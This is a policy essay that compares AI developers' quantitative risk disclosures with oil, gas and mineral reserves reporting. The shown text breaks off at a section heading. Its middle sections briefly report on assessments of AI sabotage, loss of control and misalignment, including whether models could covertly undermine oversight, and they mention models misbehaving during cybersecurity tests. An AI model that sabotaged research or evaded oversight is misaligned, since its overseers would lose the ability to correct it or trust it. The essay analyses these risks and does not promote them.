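# Making AI developers' quantitative risk disclosures comparable and enforceable: lessons from oil, gas and mineral reserves reporting

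## What must a risk statement specify before it can be compared or enforced?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. They publish risk disclosures, which are statements about how likely or how severe the harm from their models could be. Many of these appear in safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage risk as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Each company chooses its own terms, so a reader can seldom tell whether one developer's "low" is lower than another's, or what evidence would prove either rating wrong.

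Like AI developers, oil, gas and mining companies publish estimates of something outsiders cannot easily inspect, and they have done so for much longer. Over several decades, regulators and professional societies established common categories and legal definitions for those estimates, qualifications for the people who make them, and penalties for misstatement. Whether any of these measures could work for AI depends first on what an AI risk statement contains.

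Developers report mainly on four dangers. One is that a model helps someone make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues recount that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Another danger is cyberattack, where capability has improved quickly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. No model from before 2026 finished the attack, but Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, finished it in six of ten attempts.

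Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". The last danger is automated AI research, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. It has no single route to harm, but Anterola and colleagues note that it could worsen other dangers, including loss of control.

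### Five forms of disclosure

A developer can express any of these risks in five ways. The invented examples below all concern cyberattack.

| Form | What it gives | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The chance of a harmful event | "0.5 percent a year that our model helps cause an attack costing over $1 billion" |
| Expected harm | Probability multiplied by size of harm, summed over events | "$25 million a year in additional losses" |
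| Risk threshold | The level of probability, harm or expected harm above which risk is unacceptable | "We will not release a model that raises the yearly chance of such an attack by more than one percentage point" |
| Capability threshold | A description of what a model can do that triggers extra safeguards | "The model can break into a defended corporate network without human help" |
| Risk rating | An ordered verbal label | "Cyber risk: low" |

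Probability, expected harm and rating are estimates. The two kinds of threshold are limits, and they are informative about a particular model only when the developer also states whether the model has crossed them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site about the 2025 AI Action Summit, warns that the threshold terms have no universally accepted definitions.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (a paper with the same title as the OECD article), prefer risk thresholds in principle because they state directly how much risk is too much. Developers mostly use capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risks, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers. But a test of what a model can do does not show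 who will use it, how often, or with what result. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise caution that evaluation results cannot express risk on their own.

Expected harm is the form with the most arithmetic behind it. For each route to harm, Anterola and colleagues multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

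Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm with and without AI assistance, then subtract to find the model's contribution. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for an expected harm of $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the total becomes $45 million, so the model contributes $25 million a year. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $25 billion disaster has the same expected harm, though few people would regard the two situations as equivalent. An expected-harm figure therefore needs to be accompanied by the likelihood and size of the harms behind it. The method also doesn't cover every danger. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues instead base their threshold on the observed rate of AI progress.

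Current rules do not require developers to use a particular form of risk estimate. Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 3.4 of the code, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer may express its estimate as a single word such as "moderate", as a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, or as a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. Two companies could therefore both follow the measure and give the regulator estimates that it cannot compare.

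### Seven items a probability needs

A percentage means very little unless the reader also knows the event, its severity, the period, the unit covered, the baseline, whether the figure accounts for safeguards, and how uncertain the estimate is.

Event and severity are easy to confuse. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a catastrophic risk by its size, as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues point out that the dollar figure in SB 53 applies to a single incident, whereas their model adds up losses over a year. Ten attacks in a year that each cause $200 million in damage would total $2 billion, but none would reach the legal threshold. Severity can also be stated without a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave no marks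 for quantified risk tolerance to a framework that defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, partly because the framework attached no probability to any specific risk.

A risk statement must specify a period and a unit, which together determine how much exposure the number covers. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour, so every aircraft manufacturer uses the same denominator. AI has no equivalent of the flight-hour. A developer's percentage might refer to one model, everything the company runs, or the whole industry, and it might cover one year or the model's entire time in service.

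Many disclosures concern marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond a baseline, and they must specify that baseline. It can be the risk that would exist without the developer's model or the risk given everyone else's models. As of May 2025, OpenAI's biological threshold compared its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's used the online resources of 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a moving baseline may make each new model look harmless compared with the one before, even as the absolute risk rises. A fixed year prevents that but may become less relevant over time to the conditions in which attackers operate.

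Safeguards can change a figure by more than all the other items combined. Anterola and colleagues estimate the added yearly cyber losses from a model that can complete a network intrusion by itself and is open to the public. To bring those losses under $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level. Their parameters are illustrative, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. But the estimates with and without access controls differ more than sixtyfold, so a reader must know which one a company has published.

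A risk statement must also specify its uncertainty, which begins with the tests themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 56 percent for its success rate. Testers may also fail to draw out what a model can do, its abilities may improve after the assessment, and users may get round the safeguards. The EU code calls for developers to leave a safety margin for all of these. A single number does not show these uncertainties, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, especially when used to compare different kinds of risk.

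### Two invented companies

Suppose company A reports a 0.5 percent chance per year that its AI contributes to a catastrophe, and company B reports a 2 percent chance over five years. If A's annual risk stays constant, its five-year risk is about 2.5 percent, which is higher than B's even though B reported a figure four times as large.

To put B's figure on A's terms, assume that the yearly probability *p* stays the same and that one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)⁵. B puts that chance at 98 percent, so

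*p* = 1 − 0.98^(1/5) ≈ 0.0040, or about 0.40 percent a year.

B is slightly safer than A, because A's 0.5 percent a year comes to about 2.5 percent over five years, compared with B's 2 percent.

This comparison depends heavily on the assumption of a constant yearly risk, which is doubtful for a technology that changes this fast. B's five-year total of 2 percent is consistent with a constant risk, but also with one that climbs from 0.1 percent this year to 0.7 percent in the fifth. In the second case, if A's risk stays where it is, B is far safer than A today and more dangerous later.

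Now suppose A and B use different baselines. A counts every catastrophe in which its AI plays a part, while B counts only those that would not have happened without its AI. Say there is a 5 percent chance over five years that B's AI plays a part in a catastrophe. B subtracts three points for attacks that the same people would have carried out with a rival's model, and reports 2 percent. By A's method, B's risk is 5 percent over five years, or about 1.02 percent a year, which is twice A's figure.

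A difference in unit can reverse the ranking again. B's 0.40 percent might cover the whole company, while A's 0.5 percent covers only one of its four models in service. If the four carry equal and independent risks, A's total is 1 − 0.995⁴, or about 2 percent a year, five times B's. Independence is questionable, because an attacker who can choose among the four models may need only one, and then the true total is lower. Nobody outside the two companies could tell from "0.5 percent a year" and "2 percent over five years" which ranking is right.

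### Comparable, verifiable, enforceable

Two risk statements are comparable when they measure the same thing, so that a difference between their figures reflects a difference in risk. In US oil and gas regulation, the eCFR's *Disclosure of reserves* requires companies to report their reserves at the end of the fiscal year in a prescribed table, so investors can compare two companies' tables line by line.

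A statement is verifiable when someone other than its author can obtain the evidence to check it. Anterola and colleagues propose a verifiable common minimum threshold for cyber risk. A model crosses the threshold when it completes the simulated network attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget, fixed test software and a number of attempts that the testers announce beforehand. Any competent laboratory with access to the model and the simulation could repeat the test.

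A risk statement is enforceable if somebody has the authority to impose a consequence when it is false or missing, or when a company breaks a published commitment. SB 53 is a narrow example, since a developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own safety framework.

A risk statement can have one of these properties and lack another. Anterola and colleagues call their cyber threshold "verifiable now but not yet enforceable", because no institution can compel the necessary audits across companies and punish a developer whose claims fail them. SB 53 uses penalties to enforce each company's own framework, so two developers can both comply while holding themselves to very different standards. If A and B agreed on all seven items, their probabilities would become comparable but no easier to check.

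### What reserves are

Reserves are the quantities of oil, gas or minerals that a company expects to recover commercially from known deposits. No one can measure them directly, so companies estimate them from what their wells or drill holes pass through and from indirect evidence such as seismic surveys. For an oilfield, an engineer may multiply estimates of the volume of the reservoir rock, the share of it that is pore space, the share of the pore space that holds oil, and the fraction of that oil that will reach the surface. An error in any factor carries through to the result. The result also depends on prices, since oil that costs more to extract than it will sell for does not count. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Reserves Definitions* (1997), since replaced, acknowledged that every estimate is uncertain and rests on the "integrity, skill, and judgment of the evaluator".

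Investors still rely on these estimates because much of an oil company's value lies in what it has yet to produce. They also watch whether a company replaces what it pumps. RBN Energy, a consultancy, found that the rate at which US producers replaced reserves by finding and developing new ones fell below 100 percent in 2025 for the first time in more than a decade. Banks lend against reserves too, and in *How to Calculate Your RBL Borrowing Base*, a talk to petroleum evaluators in Denver, Kandel (2025) explained how a bank's engineer uses a company's data to calculate the size of its loan. A higher reserves figure can therefore support the share price, enlarge the credit line and make a shrinking company look stable. The people who prepare the figure usually work for the company or are paid by it.

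Like an oil company, an AI developer estimates something hidden, has better access to the evidence than anyone else, and has a stake in the result. But the developer gains from a low estimate, while the oil company gains from a high one. Koessler and colleagues recognise developers' incentive to produce low estimates.

A reserves estimate can eventually be checked against the amount of oil produced, but there is no equivalent count for Company A's 0.5 percent. If a company reports 100 million barrels in a field and abandons it after producing 60 million, anyone can see the shortfall, though it may take twenty years to appear and a fall in prices may explain part of it. If Company A's figure is right, the most likely outcome in any given year is that no catastrophe happens. That is still the most likely outcome if the true risk is four times as high, so a year without a catastrophe does little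 to test the figure.

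## What do AI developers publish now, and where do their statements diverge?

Anthropic comes closest to publishing statements like those of Companies A and B. In February 2026 it began issuing Risk Reports, which use words rather than numbers to rate the danger from all its models together, after taking safeguards into account. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly publish thresholds and then announce whether a particular model has reached one.

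### Anthropic's four ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four dangers. The least familiar is sabotage, in which a model tampers with the systems or decisions of an organisation that relies on it and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. For instance, the model might corrupt safety research.

| Danger | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | Very low but not negligible |
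| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

Directly under these ratings, Anthropic concludes that risks are "low" for all four dangers, using the word both for one step on the scale and for the scale as a whole. The summary gives no probability for either label. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the later August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz did not think there was a strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium", so he found the conclusion "kind of vibey".

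Anthropic assesses each danger twice, first for the marginal risk relative to other developers' systems and then for the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. For sabotage and for automated research, it gave both assessments the same label. If ten similar developers each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 1 percent, so a label such as "very low" would have to cover a tenfold range.

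The sabotage assessment contains one number about harm. Anthropic is concerned with sabotage that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by something like 50 percent or more, and reasons that the expected harm from such sabotage is about half that of the catastrophe. The 50 percent is a relative increase, so a rise from 0.02 percent to 0.03 percent counts as much as a rise from 2 percent to 3 percent. A reader would need the starting likelihood to work out the expected harm. Anthropic thinks automated research is the most likely route to globally transformative effects, but writes of this route that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

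Many numbers underlie the ratings, but they measure capability. One of Anthropic's internal test suites has a model carry out small machine-learning and alignment research projects. Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher, and Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, scored 0.613. The company still rated the risk from automated research "very low", citing among other evidence a survey of 16 technical staff. None of them thought the model could probably be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic may well have been right to give the survey more weight than the test, since matching a junior researcher falls far short of automating a whole laboratory. But outsiders cannot tell what score, or how many dissenting employees, would have changed the rating.

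The evidence on biological weapons has a similar gap. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those with only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 was just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger protections. Every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6 but gave that model the stronger protections anyway. To conclude from this ratio that the risk is "very low", someone has to judge how many people would try, how many would get past the safeguards, and how many of the resulting plans would work.

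### How the August report breaks down misalignment

In August, Anthropic replaced the sabotage category with a broader one, "misalignment in high-stakes settings", and analysed it much more formally. Anthropic defines a model as misaligned when its internal processing could affect its behaviour and a fully informed, reasonable person would consider that kind of processing unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. The risk is the total catastrophic harm expected from such processing after mitigation.

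*Making Sense of the Misalignment Risk Model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the structure. Anthropic first puts aside misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose, and harm that arrives by a route outside eight listed pathways, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. It argues that both of these risks are low. For what remains, it adds up three kinds of misalignment, and for each kind it multiplies three quantities:

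risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a wide range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
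|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

This uses the same logic as the expected-harm calculation for cyberattacks. It improves on a label alone because a critic can dispute a particular entry. Mowshowitz, for example, rejects "somewhat low" for pervasive misalignment, arguing that if Anthropic had failed to notice the problem, it would probably have failed to mitigate it too.

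Verbal ratings can't be multiplied, however. Suppose "very low" means anything from 0.01 to 1 percent, and "somewhat low" anything from 10 to 50 percent. The product for pervasive misalignment then lies between 0.001 and 0.5 percent, a 500-fold range, even before anyone estimates the size of the harm.

The entries also depend on one another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) opens its argument with the claim that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably can't undermine the company's oversight on purpose. If they could, good behaviour in tests would prove little and monitoring would catch less. The probability and mitigation entries would both get worse, so a reader should not treat three low entries in the same row as separate reassurances. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

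Two of Anthropic's ratings also seem inconsistent. It rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", yet it maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" for misalignment overall. As Mowshowitz points out, the overall risk includes the engineered risk, so it can hardly be "very low". Perhaps Anthropic used "low" loosely, to include "very low", as it did in February's summary. If the labels had numerical bounds, readers could tell whether the ratings conflict.

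In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low", one step above February's, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the new rating and the reason for it. In April, Anthropic had kept the label unchanged for a model called Mythos Preview despite finding that the risk had risen, describing it as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The label reflects both the size of the risk and Anthropic's confidence in its estimate, so when it changes, readers need the accompanying text to learn which of the two changed.

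In the August assessment of automated research, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer register increases in capability, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### Five sets of thresholds

Anthropic keeps its capability thresholds in a separate document, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version in December. The company reworded two thresholds during the year, including the one for novel weapons.

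Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusually precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, effective computing power grows ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Deciding whether progress has doubled still involves estimating how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. Anthropic treats the doubling as an early warning, and judged that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had, though METR, an independent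 evaluator, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during its development. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world systems without human help.

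These levels affect what the company does. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. That decision put the burden on showing that the model was safe. Anthropic's policy on automated research instead requires a finding that the model is capable enough, since the threshold is met if the company determines that a model qualifies. Two developers with the same inconclusive evidence could therefore announce opposite results.

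Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, covers a wider range of risks than OpenAI's framework and includes harmful manipulation, where a model systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The definitions for weapons and cyberattack refer to additional expected harm at a severe scale, as a risk threshold would. But they give neither a probability nor an amount of harm, so in practice they work as capability thresholds.

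In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta first named the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as the fully automated takeover of a corporate network protected to the best current standard. It then described scenarios that could lead to each outcome and asked how much a model would contribute. If the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the danger, the risk was critical and Meta would stop development. If the model would help significantly but not enough to carry the scenario out, the risk was high and Meta would not release the model. This approach is closer to marginal risk than the other developers' approaches, because "uniquely" depends on what an attacker could do with other tools. A model that Meta would have held back one year could become releasable the next if a competitor had released an equivalent one in the meantime.

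xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical limits in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries on an internal benchmark of dangerous requests, and to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure. Anyone with the benchmark and the model could check these figures, which is more than can be said for "very low". What they reveal about risk is another matter. Suppose a model answers 4 percent of restricted queries and so passes. If every rewording of a request had an independent 4 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 wordings would get an answer with probability 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 percent. Rewordings are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could be much lower, or higher for a skilled attacker. The benchmark score also contains no information about how much damage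 an answer would do.

### What counts as a catastrophe

xAI's 2025 framework uses the same $1 billion in damage as California's SB 53, but sets its other limit at more than 100 deaths, where the law has more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's "severe harm" begins at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost.

Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" without a figure. It uses the term in what it calls the plain meaning, for the gravest harms that advanced AI could cause, such as threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems. It deals with legal definitions, such as the one in SB 53, in a separate compliance document. Its policy offers something like a scale only for novel weapons, where it refers to an event with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

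An attack that killed 80 people and did little economic damage would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but not under any of the developers' definitions. If it killed 500, it would also meet xAI's definition, but not OpenAI's. If it killed 5,000, it would meet OpenAI's as well, but it is unclear whether it would amount to the destabilisation of global systems.

These differences strongly affect probability estimates, because smaller disasters are usually more common than larger ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than *N* people is proportional to 1/*N*. A 4 percent chance of more than 50 deaths would then imply a 2 percent chance of more than 100 and a 0.1 percent chance of more than 2,000. A developer could truthfully report 4 percent under California's death threshold or 0.1 percent under a reading of OpenAI's definition, for the same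 models. The true relationship for AI is unknown and may be nothing like 1/*N*, but a reader who sees a risk described as "low" still needs to know which definition of catastrophe the developer used.

Anthropic's high bar also affects which dangers it rates. Neither of its 2026 Risk Reports includes a rating for cyberattack, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all cover. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but finds the omission odd. The omission is even odder under California's $1 billion standard, since a single cyberattack can easily cost more than that.

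### The seven items, company by company

The table below compares the developers' main ratings and thresholds on the seven items that a probability needs. A dash means the rating or threshold comes with no general value for that item. The dates matter because developers revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

| Item | Anthropic (2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Meta (February 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
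|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons | Malicious use, loss of control |
| Severity | Plain meaning; COVID-19 scale for novel weapons | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe", without a figure | Named outcomes, without a figure | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion |
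| Period | — | — | — | — | — |
| Unit | All the company's models | One model | One model | One model | One model |
| Baseline | Other developers' systems; 2023 models for novel weapons | 2021 tools for biology; 2024 researchers for self-improvement | Past pace of progress for automated research | What attackers could do without the model | — |
| Safeguards | Counted in ratings | Not counted in the level | Not counted in the level | Counted | Counted |
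| Uncertainty | In words | — | Early-warning margin, no range | — | — |

No developer states the period that its risk claims cover. A capability threshold doesn't need one, since a model either has the capability or lacks it. But "very low risk" has no clear meaning without a period such as "per year" or "while this model is in service". Anthropic's August report gives a coverage date, 15 July 2026, which establishes which models it assessed but not how far ahead the company looked when it judged the harm they might do.

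The difference in the safeguards row is the easiest to misread. OpenAI's announcement that a model has reached High describes what the model could do without safeguards, while Anthropic's statement that risk is low already takes safeguards into account. A newspaper reader who sees both could conclude that OpenAI's model is more dangerous, though both statements could be true of the same model.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

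The most systematic comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI published in December 2025. It scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The researchers supported each of the 780 scores with quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that a company could dispute any score.

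Overall scores ran from 34 percent for Anthropic down to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would score 54 percent overall and 75 percent on governance, but only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation. That last category includes how much risk a company will accept, which matters most for comparison, and it is where developers have the least to learn from one another.

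The SaferAI researchers wanted each company to state its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on this criterion. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. The researchers argue that a company that states no tolerance still reveals one through the safeguards it adopts. But outsiders have difficulty scrutinising an unstated tolerance, and they may not notice if the company starts accepting more risk.

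There are reasons to treat the exact percentages with some caution. The criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study, and different criteria would have produced different scores. The researchers acknowledge that scoring is partly subjective. They also measured whether a commitment appears in a document, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. These limitations do little to weaken the finding on tolerance, which anyone can check by looking for a probability in the documents.

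Anthropic had not yet issued a comprehensive Risk Report when SaferAI scored the frameworks, and it has since specified several of the missing elements. It now uses the whole company as its unit of assessment, assesses marginal and industry-wide risk separately, and accounts for safeguards in its ratings. For novel weapons, its policy also specifies the attackers (a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes) and a baseline (the best AI models of 2023). Anthropic still gives no probability, time period or general figure for severity.

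On risk tolerance, Anthropic has moved the other way. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. That could be true, but the SaferAI researchers had already warned that standards can weaken across the industry when developers measure risk relative to their competitors. A developer that points to its rivals' conduct also gives outsiders no fixed limit to hold it to.

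### Why developers avoid numbers

Developers' best argument for not publishing numerical risk estimates is that they don't know the numbers. Meta wrote in its 2025 framework that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to yield definitive quantitative measures of risk. Anthropic's staff could not agree on how likely automated research was to cause harm, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes that could settle the disagreement.

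Another argument is that the field changes too quickly for a company to commit itself in advance. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the model is safe. It acknowledges that this flexibility means one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Anthropic's own test results support the concern about speed, since a threshold tied to one of the research suites on which Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum score would have been obsolete within months.

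Another objection is the false precision that Ziosi and colleagues warn about. A developer that publishes 0.3 percent seems to be claiming that it can tell 0.3 from 0.4, and no developer can. This is a good objection to a single figure but a much weaker one to a range such as "between 0.01 and 1 percent a year", which is openly imprecise. "Very low" may cover a range just as wide, and the reader has to guess where it ends.

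A company that publishes a wide range may have to admit that it doesn't know whether its models are acceptable. If the most risk it would accept were 0.1 percent a year, for example, a range from 0.01 to 1 percent would extend both above and below that limit. The company can avoid this admission by describing the risk only as "very low".

Anthropic could publish numerical risk estimates even if its staff disagree. When it asked 16 employees how much Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity, it published both the range of answers, 30 to 700 percent, and the median, 100 percent. It could ask the people who assess catastrophic risk for a yearly probability and publish the results in the same way. If half of them answered 0.01 percent and the other half 1 percent, readers would learn that the estimates differ by a factor of 100, which they can't learn from "very low."

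## How do reserves standards turn uncertain estimates into common categories?

Like "very low", "proved" is a verbal label, but US securities law defines it, attaches a probability to it, and specifies the price companies must assume when they apply it. An oil company that calls 100 million barrels proved has to meet the same definition as its competitors.

Efforts to standardise reserves definitions began in the 1930s and at first covered only proved reserves, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), or PRMS, the oil and gas industry's main classification system. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its own definition in 1978 and rewrote it in 2008.

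### Proved, probable and possible

Current US rules, set out in the eCFR's *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities*, define proved reserves as quantities that a company can estimate with "reasonable certainty" to be economically producible from known reservoirs, under existing conditions, before its right to operate expires.

For thirty years, the SEC's rule on proved reserves required "reasonable certainty" without defining it. *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting*, which the SEC adopted in December 2008, defined the phrase according to the company's method. If the company calculates probabilities, there must be at least a 90 percent chance that it will recover the stated quantity or more. Otherwise, it must have "a high degree of confidence" in the estimate. The rule also requires that, as new data arrive, the estimate of what the field will yield over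 its lifetime be much more likely to rise or stay the same than to fall. Without this requirement, "a high degree of confidence" would sound as vague as an AI developer's rating. One downward revision proves little, since an estimate with a 90 percent chance of being met will sometimes be too high, but a company that revises its proved estimates down as often as up is probably not applying the standard.

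The 2008 changes also defined two less certain categories, with these tests for companies that use probabilities:

| Quantity | Minimum chance of recovering at least this much | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 90 percent | 1P, P90 |
| Proved plus probable | 50 percent | 2P, P50 |
| Proved plus probable plus possible | 10 percent | 3P, P10 |

The percentages apply to running totals. Suppose a field has a 90 percent chance of yielding at least 60 million barrels, a 50 percent chance of at least 100 million and a 10 percent chance of at least 150 million. Its proved reserves are 60 million barrels, its probable reserves are the next 40 million, and its possible reserves are the 50 million after that. The three categories add up to 150 million barrels, but the field has only a 10 percent chance of yielding that much. In staff guidance, the SEC (2013) tells companies that make separate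 deterministic estimates for the three categories not to combine them into one total.

The US rule also ties "proved" to physical evidence. Suppose a well passes through oil down to 2,000 metres and stops before it reaches water, so nobody knows how much deeper the oil goes. The company can count only the oil above 2,000 metres as proved, unless other data and reliable technology show with reasonable certainty that the oil goes deeper. Two engineers with different guesses about how deep the oil goes should therefore use the same depth.

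### Fixed prices, methods and deadlines

Engineers who agree about a field's geology can still disagree about its reserves if one expects oil to sell for $90 a barrel and the other expects $50. The US rule removes this disagreement by prescribing the price. Companies must use the simple average of the prices on the first day of each month in the 12 months before the reporting period ends, unless a contract sets the price.

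Suppose oil sells for $80 on the first of each month from January to June and for $50 from July to December. The average is $65, so a field that costs $60 a barrel to produce counts towards reserves, even though each barrel would lose $10 at December's price. The reserves figure is therefore a poor guide to what the field is worth. The SEC accepted this limitation because it wanted to give investors "comparable information about volumes, not fair value".

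Some commenters on the proposal, including the accounting firm Deloitte, preferred futures prices or management's own forecasts, which companies use in their planning. The SEC replied that such forecasts could differ widely and still be reasonable. Two companies' reserves might then differ because one was more optimistic about prices, when investors wanted to compare the oil itself. Companies may still add a table showing investors how their reserves would change at other prices.

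Until the change, companies used the price on the last day of the financial year, so one day's trading could affect the whole year's estimate. Most commenters welcomed an average because it would smooth out short-term and seasonal swings. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, objected that volatility reflects the real economics of the industry. This is a fair point about value but a weaker objection to a figure meant for comparing quantities.

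Companies must also assume existing operating methods and government regulations. They can't count oil that depends on a new recovery technique until they have evidence that the technique works in that reservoir or a similar one. They also can't count oil they would produce after their licence expires, unless renewal is reasonably certain.

To keep companies' figures comparable, the SEC rejected part of the industry's definition of reserves. Under the industry standard, PRMS, reserves must be "commercial", which depends partly on the return a company demands before it will invest. A company that demands 15 percent might exclude a field that a company accepting 8 percent would include. The US rule requires only that revenue will exceed costs.

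Undrilled locations count only if the company has adopted a plan to drill them within five years, unless specific circumstances justify a longer period. Under the SEC staff's guidance, adopting a plan means making a final investment decision, not just intending to develop the field. An offshore platform or a remote location may justify more time, but wanting the field to last longer does not. Deciding to spend the money on better prospects counts against an extension. The deadline keeps companies from counting oil they have no firm plan to produce, and it gives investors a date by which to expect drilling.

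### Two kinds of uncertainty

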